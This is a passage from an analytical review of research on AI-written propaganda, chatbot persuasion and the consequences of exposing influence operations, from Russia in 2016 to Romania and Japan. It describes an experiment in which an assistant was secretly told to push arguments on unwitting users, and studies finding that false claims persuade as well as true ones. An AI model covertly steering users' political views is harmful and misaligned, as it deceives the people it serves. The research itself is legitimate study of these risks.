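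The comparison also overstates the possible effect, because everyone in the sample used Twitter but only about 21% of American adults did. If Twitter users made up the same share of voters, a 0.78-point shift among them would have switched about 0.16% of all votes. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the margin would have moved by about 0.33 points, less than half of what Hillary Clinton needed in Wisconsin. The posts could have tipped Wisconsin only if they had a much larger effect there than elsewhere. A 0.33-point change in the margin would have flipped Michigan, which Trump won by about 0.2 points, but he would still have won the presidency without it.

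These findings come from observational data. Nobody assigned the Russian posts at random, and the people who received them differed from those who didn't. Comparing each person's views before and after accounts for some of those differences but not all. The study also excludes Facebook, Instagram and the hacking of political targets, so it can't be used to determine the overall effect of Russian interference in 2016.

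Earlier evidence was weaker. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users twice, a month apart, in late 2017. They found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no significant effect on six measures, including dislike of the other party and political ideology. But their main analysis compared 1,106 people with only 44 who had first interacted with the accounts during that month, and by then Twitter had removed many of the accounts. More usefully, they found that users with one-sided networks and a strong interest in politics were the most likely to interact with the accounts, and the views of such people are hard to push any further.

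### Propaganda articles written by AI

People who read propaganda often believe it. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles, each on a different topic, from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics, then said whether they agreed with the main claim. For comparison, each person also judged the claims on the other four topics without reading about them.

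Of the respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When the researchers improved GPT-3's instructions and kept only the most persuasive of its three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%.

These effects are large, but the test conditions made persuasion easy. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Most Americans presumably had no opinion about that, and respondents answered the question right after reading an article that asserted it, with no rebuttal. Someone who agrees under those conditions has accepted a piece of news without yet finding a reason to doubt it. Persuading people in this way is useful to a propagandist, but it is much easier than changing their votes.

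GPT-3 is now very old, and the more lasting question is how AI changes a working operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. Around 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers learned this from notes the model had left in the published text, including one stating that the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats in a negative light.

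After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times that of even its busier earlier months, and its articles covered a wider range of topics. To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Both sets of articles raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

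AI therefore let the operators publish more articles without making them less persuasive, although other things at the site may have changed at the same time. It is less clear how much this helped them. Most of the articles were there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The important stories were a dozen or more fabrications planted among them. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The survey experiment compared samples of the site's Ukraine coverage, so it does not measure how well the fabrications worked.

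### AI against expert persuaders

Unlike an article, current models can answer a reader's objections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

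*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers a much more demanding comparison than advertisements. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

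The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Some debaters later made a second attempt, after eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
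| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, for both humans and AI. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12.

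The most useful result for a propagandist may be that the claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied to them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference is large, but donating part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote.

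The effects on opinion had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Even a small lasting effect is notable after one conversation, but an influence operation whose effect faded at the same rate as the AI's would keep only about a seventh of it over that period.

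### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those participants had agreed to a discussion, and the researchers paid them for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it inserts an argument when it can. They built a working assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters, mostly from California and Florida. After the participants had used the assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

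For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject only when it fit naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

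Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effects on a hypothetical ballot proposal for a basic income of $1,500 a month. Covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which can't be distinguished from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

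The most obvious problem was getting the material to people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page, along with suggested questions about money and the economy, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because they expected it to come up easily, yet the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

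Missed deliveries explain only part of the gap, however. Being in the covert group raised people's chance of receiving the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who received the argument because of their assignment. Missed deliveries therefore account for a factor of about two in a tenfold difference, and the arguments also had much less effect on the people who received them.

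The covert argument probably had less effect partly because it was shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot's arguments. Timing probably mattered too, because researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had included an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the rapid fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much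 of the 21 points would have lasted.

Even though the persuasion was subtle, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If a company made its assistant argue more forcefully, it would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

### From the laboratory to the feed

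*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, and *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion makes people view the message. If an operation could draw one voter in a hundred into the kind of conversation that moved British opinion by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, and about 0.02 several months later.

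Even one in a hundred would be ambitious. Conversations in the British experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would listen to a stranger's political arguments for that long without being paid. Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, weeks before the midterms, in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Their experiment also gave the persuader control of an assistant that people already used every week. Most propagandists lack that advantage, and an operator with a few hundred fake accounts has to start each conversation from scratch.

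Attention matters for articles and posts too. Goldstein and colleagues turned away anyone who failed an attention check and dropped those who finished the survey in under three minutes, so their readers were more careful than the average person scrolling through a feed such as Twitter's, where a post may be on screen for only a second.

Experiments also leave out competing messages. Participants hear one side of one question, usually with no opposing argument and no time to look anything up. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the average feed contained about 35 posts from news organisations and politicians for every Russian post, not counting posts by friends. Many of those 35 were probably about the same two candidates, whom people had been hearing about for decades.

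The evidence is weaker for two other common explanations, lack of trust and lack of repetition. People who distrust a source should be harder to persuade. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was larger among those who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance. Only 38.7% of Goldstein and colleagues' respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet agreement with its claims nearly doubled, so readers apparently absorbed claims from articles that many of them did not trust.

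Real operations should have an advantage over experiments because they can repeat their message for months. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be too low because each person read only one article on a topic. The eight-week experiment gives that idea little support. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 covert arguments each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions shifted no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect either. Still, even the first group received only about two brief remarks in two months, and a propagandist who reached the same person every day might have more effect.

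### Could a small average hide a larger effect?

Someone who fears AI propaganda can accept all of this and reply that averages are the wrong thing to look at.

Velez and colleagues warn that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. But a one-point shift applies only to people who are exposed to the material. If a chatbot company secretly favoured one side and a quarter of voters used its product, a one-point shift among those users would switch 0.25% of votes and move the margin by half a point, enough to decide some elections. If an operation reached one voter in a hundred, the same effect would move the margin by 0.02 points, which would matter only in a virtual tie. The concern about close elections therefore applies much more strongly to the owner of a popular chatbot than to a typical network of fake accounts.

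The material could also have a larger effect on a narrow group, though the experiments offer little support for this. Goldstein and colleagues found fairly similar effects across parties, ages and news habits. In the British experiments, AI beat the human persuaders by a statistically significant margin in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so its advantage did not depend on a few susceptible people. The field studies do less to rule out such an effect. About 15 people accounted for most of the viewings in 2016, so Eady and colleagues had almost no way to tell whether heavy viewing had changed a particular kind of person. None of these studies set out to find people close to committing violence, for example, and a survey of about a thousand Twitter users would be unlikely to include any.

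The reply is most convincing for unfamiliar issues. The original propaganda articles that raised agreement by 23 percentage points made claims most readers had probably never come across. Opinions about famous politicians are harder to shift, even for an AI. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, chatbot conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is more than advertisements usually achieve but less than a third of what the AI achieved on British policy questions in the longer conversations. An operation that spreads a new accusation against an obscure official, or a rumour about a country its audience knows little about, may therefore persuade a larger share of its viewers than the evidence from 2016 suggests.

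Propaganda might also work by changing what the press covers, and most of the field evidence could not detect this. Eady and colleagues compared people according to how many Russian posts they had received. If a Russian story had spread from Twitter to television, it could have reached people regardless of how many posts they had received, and the comparison would have missed any change in opinion they shared. The study by Bail and colleagues has the same limitation, and in PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, Bail acknowledges that they did not examine whether the Russian accounts had influenced the news cycle or public trust. DC Weekly's yacht story shows how propaganda could reach people indirectly, since Americans could hear it from a member of Congress without visiting the site.

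One study could in principle have detected these indirect effects. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the Russian accounts posted about 35% less on Russian public holidays, which have no obvious connection with American politics. On 15 such holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the Democrats' implied chance of winning the presidency on the betting market PredictIt was about one percentage point higher, and the Republicans' about one point lower. The study found no such difference on ordinary American holidays.

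The study's design is clever, but its result runs against the rest of the field evidence and is hard to believe as a measure of persuasion. A one-point change in the chance of winning is much smaller than a one-point change in the vote, and it reflects what gamblers expected, which may differ from what voters thought. The Democrats' odds peaked on the holiday itself and then fell back. If Russian posts had been changing voters' minds, one quiet day should have made little difference, because the people already persuaded would have stayed persuaded. The brief rise looks more like traders responding to the mood of that day's posts. The study also covers only fifteen holidays, and a broader index of happiness on Twitter showed no holiday effect.

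Almond and colleagues do not attribute the whole movement to the Twitter accounts, since other Russian operators presumably took the same days off. Their study leaves open the possibility that the campaign had effects that a survey of its viewers would miss. Eady and colleagues also allow for this, and suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from Americans' belief that it had worked.

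## What happened after state operations were exposed?

Journalists exposed the Internet Research Agency more than a year before the 2016 election, but this had very little effect, and the agency kept operating. In June 2015, Adrian Chen described the agency's St Petersburg office in *The New York Times Magazine*, and reported that its staff posed as Americans and had spread a hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant. When Facebook announced in September 2017 that it had found the agency's accounts and advertisements, the reaction lasted for years. Americans could have learned roughly the same thing about the agency both times, so something besides exposure must explain the different reactions.

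When a government acts after an influence operation is exposed, it is usually hard to tell whether the exposure prompted the action or the government would have acted anyway. The order of events often helps to distinguish the two.

### The Internet Research Agency after 2016

Nobody outside the platforms knew the size of the agency's audience before the exposure. The figures came out in stages afterwards. Facebook first disclosed about $100,000 of advertising. In December 2018, two research teams that analysed platform data for the US Senate reported that the unpaid posts had mattered far more. Their figures, which Leonid Bershidsky discussed in a column carried by The Moscow Times, included the 126 million people on Facebook mentioned earlier, another 20 million on Instagram, and 183 million Instagram likes.

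Bershidsky thought these numbers meant little. He cited a study that used control groups to measure how many extra sales 15 commercial campaigns on Facebook had produced. Only eight had an effect distinguishable from zero. He also suspected that the early attention to advertising had suited Facebook, which first responded by making its political ad sales more transparent and cracked down on fake accounts later.

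In February 2018, Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the agency, and the US Treasury sanctioned the agency the following month. None of the 13 has stood trial. One of the companies contested the charges in court, but the Justice Department dropped the case against it in March 2020, shortly before the trial, partly to avoid revealing sensitive evidence.

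The platforms' changes probably mattered more. Facebook began verifying political advertisers' identities, opened a public archive of their ads, and started announcing the covert networks it removed. Much of what outsiders now know about influence operations comes from disclosures that companies began making in response to this one.

The long dispute over whether Donald Trump won fairly can't safely be attributed to the exposure of the troll accounts alone, because Russia also ran a separate operation in 2016. Its military intelligence service stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published them. The party's chairwoman announced her resignation within days of the first release. The emails' effect on the election result remains unresolved. It can't be judged from the audience of the troll accounts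 or from the study of Twitter users' votes, because the emails were genuine and national news organisations covered them for weeks.

Several of the strongest reactions were to the hacking. The FBI opened its investigation of possible links between the Trump campaign and Russia in July 2016, after a tip that Russia had offered to help by releasing damaging material about Clinton. In December 2016, President Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and sanctioned two Russian intelligence services. Facebook first publicly identified the agency's accounts nine months later. The investigation, the expulsions and much of the argument about the election would have happened even if those accounts had stayed hidden.

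Americans still dispute whether Russian activity affected the outcome of the 2016 election. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies said they had not assessed the question, which left both parties free to answer it themselves. As late as July 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, accused Obama's officials of manufacturing intelligence about Russia's role. The exposure of the troll accounts added a memorable number to the dispute, Facebook's estimate that as many as 126 million people may have seen their posts. But no one can separate the distrust this exposure caused from the distrust caused by the hacking, the FBI investigation, and a result that depended on about 78,000 votes in three states.

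### The Pentagon's fake accounts

In August 2022, the network analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of fake accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The accounts had promoted American interests, mainly in Central Asia and the Middle East, and their tweets received about half a like on average. A month later, *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its covert online operations.

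In *Why the Pentagon’s Disinformation Campaigns Crashed and Burned*, published in The National Interest, Tom Robertson wrote that the platforms had removed roughly 150 accounts and that the overwhelming majority had gained little or no traction. He urged the Pentagon to ask whether such operations work at all, and doubted that even the most heavily organised ones had ever changed an audience's behaviour much. Engagement counts cannot support so broad a claim, but this network's posts averaged half a like and probably changed few minds.

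Publicity probably prompted the Pentagon's review. According to *The Washington Post*, a Facebook executive had privately warned the Pentagon in 2020 that its fake accounts were easy to spot. The military kept using such accounts, and the wide review came only after outsiders had described them publicly. The review's effects are harder to know because the Pentagon did not publish its findings.

In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to disparage China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, where it was the first Covid vaccine available. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former US officials. Nobody knows how many Filipinos saw the posts or delayed vaccination because of them. Vaccination rates were low at the time, but many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a scandal over a dengue vaccine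 a few years earlier.

Exposure came too late to limit that harm. The White House had told the military to stop its anti-vaccine messages in 2021, three years before the public learned of them. The official reaction in Manila was fairly restrained. The health department wanted the authorities to investigate, and a Senate committee led by Imee Marcos, the president's sister, held a hearing. Reuters later reported that, in a document dated 25 June, the Pentagon had admitted "missteps" to the Philippine defence department and said it had improved its oversight since 2022.

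The US-Philippine alliance easily survived the exposure. On 30 July, the United States announced $500 million in military aid to the Philippines. The Philippines was confronting Chinese ships in the South China Sea and had good reason not to quarrel with Washington. General Dynamics IT, the contractor that had worked on the campaign, had won a new $493 million military contract in February, according to Reuters, even though an internal review had faulted its tradecraft.

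Of the operations discussed here, the Philippine campaign may have done the most direct harm, since people who avoid a vaccine can die. But its exposure had much milder consequences for its sponsor than the exposure of the Russian troll accounts had for Russia, so the severity of the reaction is a poor guide to how harmful an operation was.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is perhaps the most dramatic case of an exposed online campaign changing political events. The campaign may have reached a large part of the electorate, so the case does not show that a trivial operation can have huge effects.

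Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who was polling below 1% at the start of November, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November with 22.9% of the vote. *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), an analysis by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted 1.4 billion TikTok views for the campaign's twelve most popular hashtags, or about 74 views for every resident of Romania.

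The figure overstates reach, and nobody knows by how much. It includes viewers abroad and people who watched hundreds of videos, and some of the views may have been automated. In an experiment for the news outlet Recorder.ro, a Romanian entrepreneur invented a politician and got a video about him a million views in an hour. But Georgescu's own account had more than 540,000 followers by the time of the vote, and over two million people voted for him after a campaign run almost entirely on social media. He could hardly have won those votes without a large real audience.

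President Klaus Iohannis exposed the campaign by declassifying intelligence documents on 4 December. One was the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). It described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, and a Telegram channel with instructions for supporters on what to post and how to get around TikTok's checks. It also named a Romanian, Bogdan Peșchir, who had paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users involved in promoting Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

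The service concluded that this coordinated campaign had secured Georgescu's victory. Its evidence was that his poll numbers rose while the campaign was under way. It did not estimate how he would have done without the hidden accounts and payments, and some data in its own note suggests genuine enthusiasm. TikTok had found 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in all their videos. Only 76 existed purely to promote Georgescu, and most of the rest belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. TikTok also identified 83 accounts that had left 2,912 comments in a pattern designed to exploit its algorithm, but almost a quarter of those comments came from Georgescu's official account.

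The evidence about Russia was weaker than much of the coverage implied. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the declassified intelligence accused Russia of running thousands of accounts to promote Georgescu, but the intelligence service's note does not attribute the 25,000 accounts to Russia. It mentions a separate network, affiliated with the Russian outlet Sputnik, that TikTok had found targeting Romanians and Moldovans. The accusation of Russian "hybrid actions" appears in Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), which summarised material from two intelligence services and the interior ministry. DFRLab wrote that month that nobody had found ties between Georgescu's campaign and Russian-affiliated groups. By mid-2025, according to VSquare, no one had yet been able to prove the Russian influence that the documents suggested.

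The Constitutional Court annulled the first round on 6 December, before anyone could settle the matter. This was two days after the declassification and two days before the runoff. The court had initially accepted the result, according to GZERO Media's *In historic first, Romania annuls election over claims of TikTok interference*. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* reports that the court cited the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, and violations involving "state actors", whom other Romanian authorities identified as Russia. Elena Lasconi, the centrist due to face Georgescu in the runoff, condemned the decision. The Record quoted her argument that nine million Romanians had already expressed their preference.

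### Who paid for the influencers?

Later that month, the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for part of the TikTok campaign. According to Euronews (2024), a contractor, Kensington Communications, picked about 130 influencers, who followed a script about the qualities a future president should have. Some of them then wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. The campaign gathered 2.4 million views.

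The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs had already described these videos in its declassified note, but had not identified the party as the customer. It counted about 130 accounts that posted them, most of which had not marked the videos as paid publicity. One of the declassified documents had likened the campaign to a Russian one in Ukraine.

Kensington denied promoting Georgescu. In Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, Kensington said it had chosen the hashtag "balance and sincerity" and that someone changed it to "balance and verticality" on FameUp, the platform that connected advertisers with influencers. It also denied responsibility for changes to the script. PNL may therefore have paid for a generic campaign that someone else diverted to benefit Georgescu.

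This finding damaged the official account of a foreign operation, but it doesn't explain Georgescu's rise either, because the influencers drew 2.4 million views, less than 0.2% of the 1.4 billion that DFRLab counted. Investigators saw hidden sponsorship and a coordinated script, both common in Russian operations. But at least some of the money came from a mainstream Romanian party, so the evidence doesn't support calling the whole campaign a state operation.

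### The rerun and its aftermath

In March 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. A judge in Ploiești tried to overturn the annulment the next month, but the High Court reversed that decision, according to EDMO (2025), a European network that monitors disinformation. Meanwhile, other candidates were making heavy use of his methods on TikTok, as Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over* reported.

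George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR, won 41% in the new first round on 4 May. He and Georgescu had won about 37% between them in November, so the annulment had evidently not reduced support for nationalist candidates. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, had not run in the election that the court annulled, but he won the new runoff with 53.6%.

The affair is still unsettled. Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* that in August 2026 the High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to begin. Prosecutors accuse them of actions against the constitutional order, over an alleged plan for violence after the annulment. On their account, the plan was a reaction to the annulment, which was itself a reaction to the exposure of the influence operation.

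In November 2026, AUR published its own report on the annulment. The party argued that the accusation of Russian interference had served as a common language for several interests, according to Cristescu's *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor* (2026). President Dan then said in Brussels that Russian interference had not been the legal ground for the annulment. Hours later he clarified that Moscow had still tried to manipulate the election, as Elbers recounts in *2024* (2026). Both statements can be true, but they gave each side something to quote. Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted on the second anniversary that Romanians had still not received an official report. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) plausibly argues that each camp found its own explanation because there was no convincing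 one based on clear evidence.

The declassification was very probably the immediate cause of the annulment, since the court reversed its decision within four days of accepting the result, and the documents were the main new development. But Iohannis released the documents because Georgescu had won. A poll taken the week before the vote had put Georgescu sixth. If he had finished sixth, the same accounts and payments might have led only to a fine and some press coverage. The annulment depended on both the exposure and an electoral success that the campaign may have helped to produce.

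### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

China's campaign against the Japanese prime minister is much closer to a trivial operation that drew an outsized reaction. The posts that OpenAI found had hardly any viewers.

The plan that ChatGPT refused to help with in October 2025 achieved far less than it aimed to. According to OpenAI, after Takaichi criticised the treatment of ethnic Mongolians in China, the user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, wanted to spread hostile comments about her, attack her stance on immigration, and send complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. The plan also aimed to blame her for the cost of living, portray her as far right, and stir up anger about American tariffs. According to the later status report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

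The user's wider reports suggest that poor results were normal. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. By its own count, fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

Some of these teams' other work did not need this kind of audience. They published dissidents' personal information, circulated a false obituary of one dissident, and claimed to have filed thousands of abuse reports to get another's X account restricted. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the account but could not establish why. Harassment can harm its target without persuading anyone or being exposed, so view counts understate what such teams can do.

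When OpenAI published its findings on 25 February 2026, the scale of the effort attracted more attention than its tiny audience. Ben Nimmo told reporters that the Chinese operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", a description quoted near the top of Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Two days later, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, warned that the situation threatened the foundations of democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026).

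His statement may also have reflected other evidence. Khabarhub's *Digital shadows over Tokyo* (2026) describes a separate investigation that month by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found more than 330 pro-Beijing accounts. Dozens of them had attacked Takaichi around the time of her election victory, though individual posts often drew little engagement. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the findings "groundless".

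On the day of Kihara's statement, the governing Liberal Democratic Party approved plans for an upgraded intelligence bureau and a compulsory register of foreign governments' agents. The party had agreed on both ideas with its coalition partner in October 2025, four months before OpenAI published anything, so the exposure did not produce the plans, though it may have made them easier to defend. Japan was still expanding its intelligence work that autumn, in response to repeated warnings about foreign influence on social media, according to *Japan baut seine Geheimdienste gegen ausländische Einflussnahme aus* (Ziegler, 2026).

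Relations between China and Japan were already very bad, so they can't show whether exposure hurt China. Takaichi had suggested in November that a Chinese attack on Taiwan might warrant a Japanese military response, and China had restricted exports to 40 Japanese companies and organisations in the same week as OpenAI's report. Takaichi had also just won a snap election decisively, so nobody in Japan had plausible grounds to dispute the result because of the operation.

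### How often does exposure have consequences?

Nobody seems to have counted how many exposures lead to anything beyond brief news coverage. A proper count would cover every network that platforms and researchers exposed in a given period, and include any sanctions, charges, official inquiries, policy changes or diplomatic disputes that followed within a year or two. It would have to exclude account removals, since these usually accompany an exposure.

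A rough guess is that fewer than one in ten removals led to official consequences. Meta had removed more than 200 networks by December 2022, and it is hard to find even ten well-known cases where such consequences followed. The true rate could be higher, because a unit may quietly lose its budget or a local inquiry may never make international news. It could also be much lower, because most of the networks Meta removed were domestic, and when a ruling party runs a network, the officials who should investigate it may work for that party.

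Exposing an operation can also harm people who had no part in it. In January 2021, days before Uganda's presidential election, Facebook removed accounts that it had linked to the country's information ministry. President Museveni's government retaliated by blocking Facebook throughout the country.

OpenAI's February 2026 report described four covert influence operations, so the source and date of exposure are the same for all of them. The campaign against Takaichi had the smallest visible audience of the four, but it was the one that drew a statement from a national government within two days. The other three, Fish Food, Trolling Stone and No Bell, seem to have provoked nothing comparable. Four cases are weak evidence, but in these the prominence of the target predicted the reaction better than the size of the audience did.

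The famous cases differ in ways that may explain their aftermath.

| Exposure | Known audience | Disputed election result | Person accused of benefiting | Main official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2015 | Uncounted | No | None | Little or none |
| Internet Research Agency, 2017 | Up to 126 million on Facebook | Yes | Donald Trump | Indictments and sanctions |
| Pentagon accounts, 2022 | About half a like per tweet | No | None | Internal review |
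| Anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines, 2024 | Uncounted | No | None | Senate hearing and admission of missteps |
| Georgescu campaign, 2024 | 1.4 billion hashtag views, reach unknown | Yes | Călin Georgescu | Annulled first round |
| Campaign against Takaichi, 2026 | At most 108 views for any post found | No | None | Government warning |

The two exposures with the most serious consequences both followed a surprise victory by the candidate the operation had favoured. A narrow result makes even a small effect seem decisive, and when a domestic candidate benefits, opponents have a reason to pursue the story and supporters have a reason to deny it. But a close election is not enough by itself. Rally Forge reached far more Facebook users around the 2020 election than the Russian networks did, but its preferred candidate lost, its sponsor was American, and its exposure caused no comparable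 dispute.

A sponsor's power is a weaker predictor of whether an exposure will matter than a disputed election is. Iran's government is powerful, but few people remember its STORM-2035 operation. Power also protects a sponsor from punishment. The United States could sanction a company in St Petersburg with little harm to itself, whereas the Philippines depended on the US military, which had deceived Filipinos. The Pentagon's review suggests that an exposure can matter without a disputed election if the sponsor's superiors find it embarrassing and have the authority to intervene.

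Political shocks also lead to exposures. Facebook searched for Russian accounts under intense pressure after Trump's victory, and Iohannis declassified the intelligence files after Georgescu's. Nobody may look for similar campaigns behind losing candidates. A list of famous exposures will therefore overstate the effects of exposure, because some of the turmoil began before anyone exposed the operation.

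## What happened after commercial and private operations were exposed?

Exposure has put some influence contractors out of business, but their clients have usually issued a denial and faced no penalty. Facebook received the largest penalty in the cases below, though it neither ran nor paid for the operation involved.

A client can claim that it asked a firm for publicity and knew nothing about the methods. Sometimes this is why it hired the firm. According to The New Arab's *Israel reportedly organised online disinformation campaign to gain US support*, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry had a private organisation run one campaign because it feared exposure. A denial can also be true, because firms subcontract and a client may never have asked how the work gets done.

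Clients also have trouble checking what they have bought. They usually can't see how many real people viewed the posts or changed their minds, so they depend on the contractor's own figures. Undercover reporters recorded Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors, claiming to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. Forbidden Stories found this hard to verify. Even if it is true, a contractor that works mainly for front-runners will win most of its elections without persuading anyone. According to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, the group charged millions of dollars. Reporters confirmed that it could get into targets' messaging accounts and run campaigns with fake profiles, but this doesn't show that its work decided any election.

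A contractor can buy fake engagement to make its operation look successful. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation*, researchers bought over 100,000 units of fake engagement on seven platforms, delivered by more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts. They found that it was still cheap and easy to get.

### Cambridge Analytica

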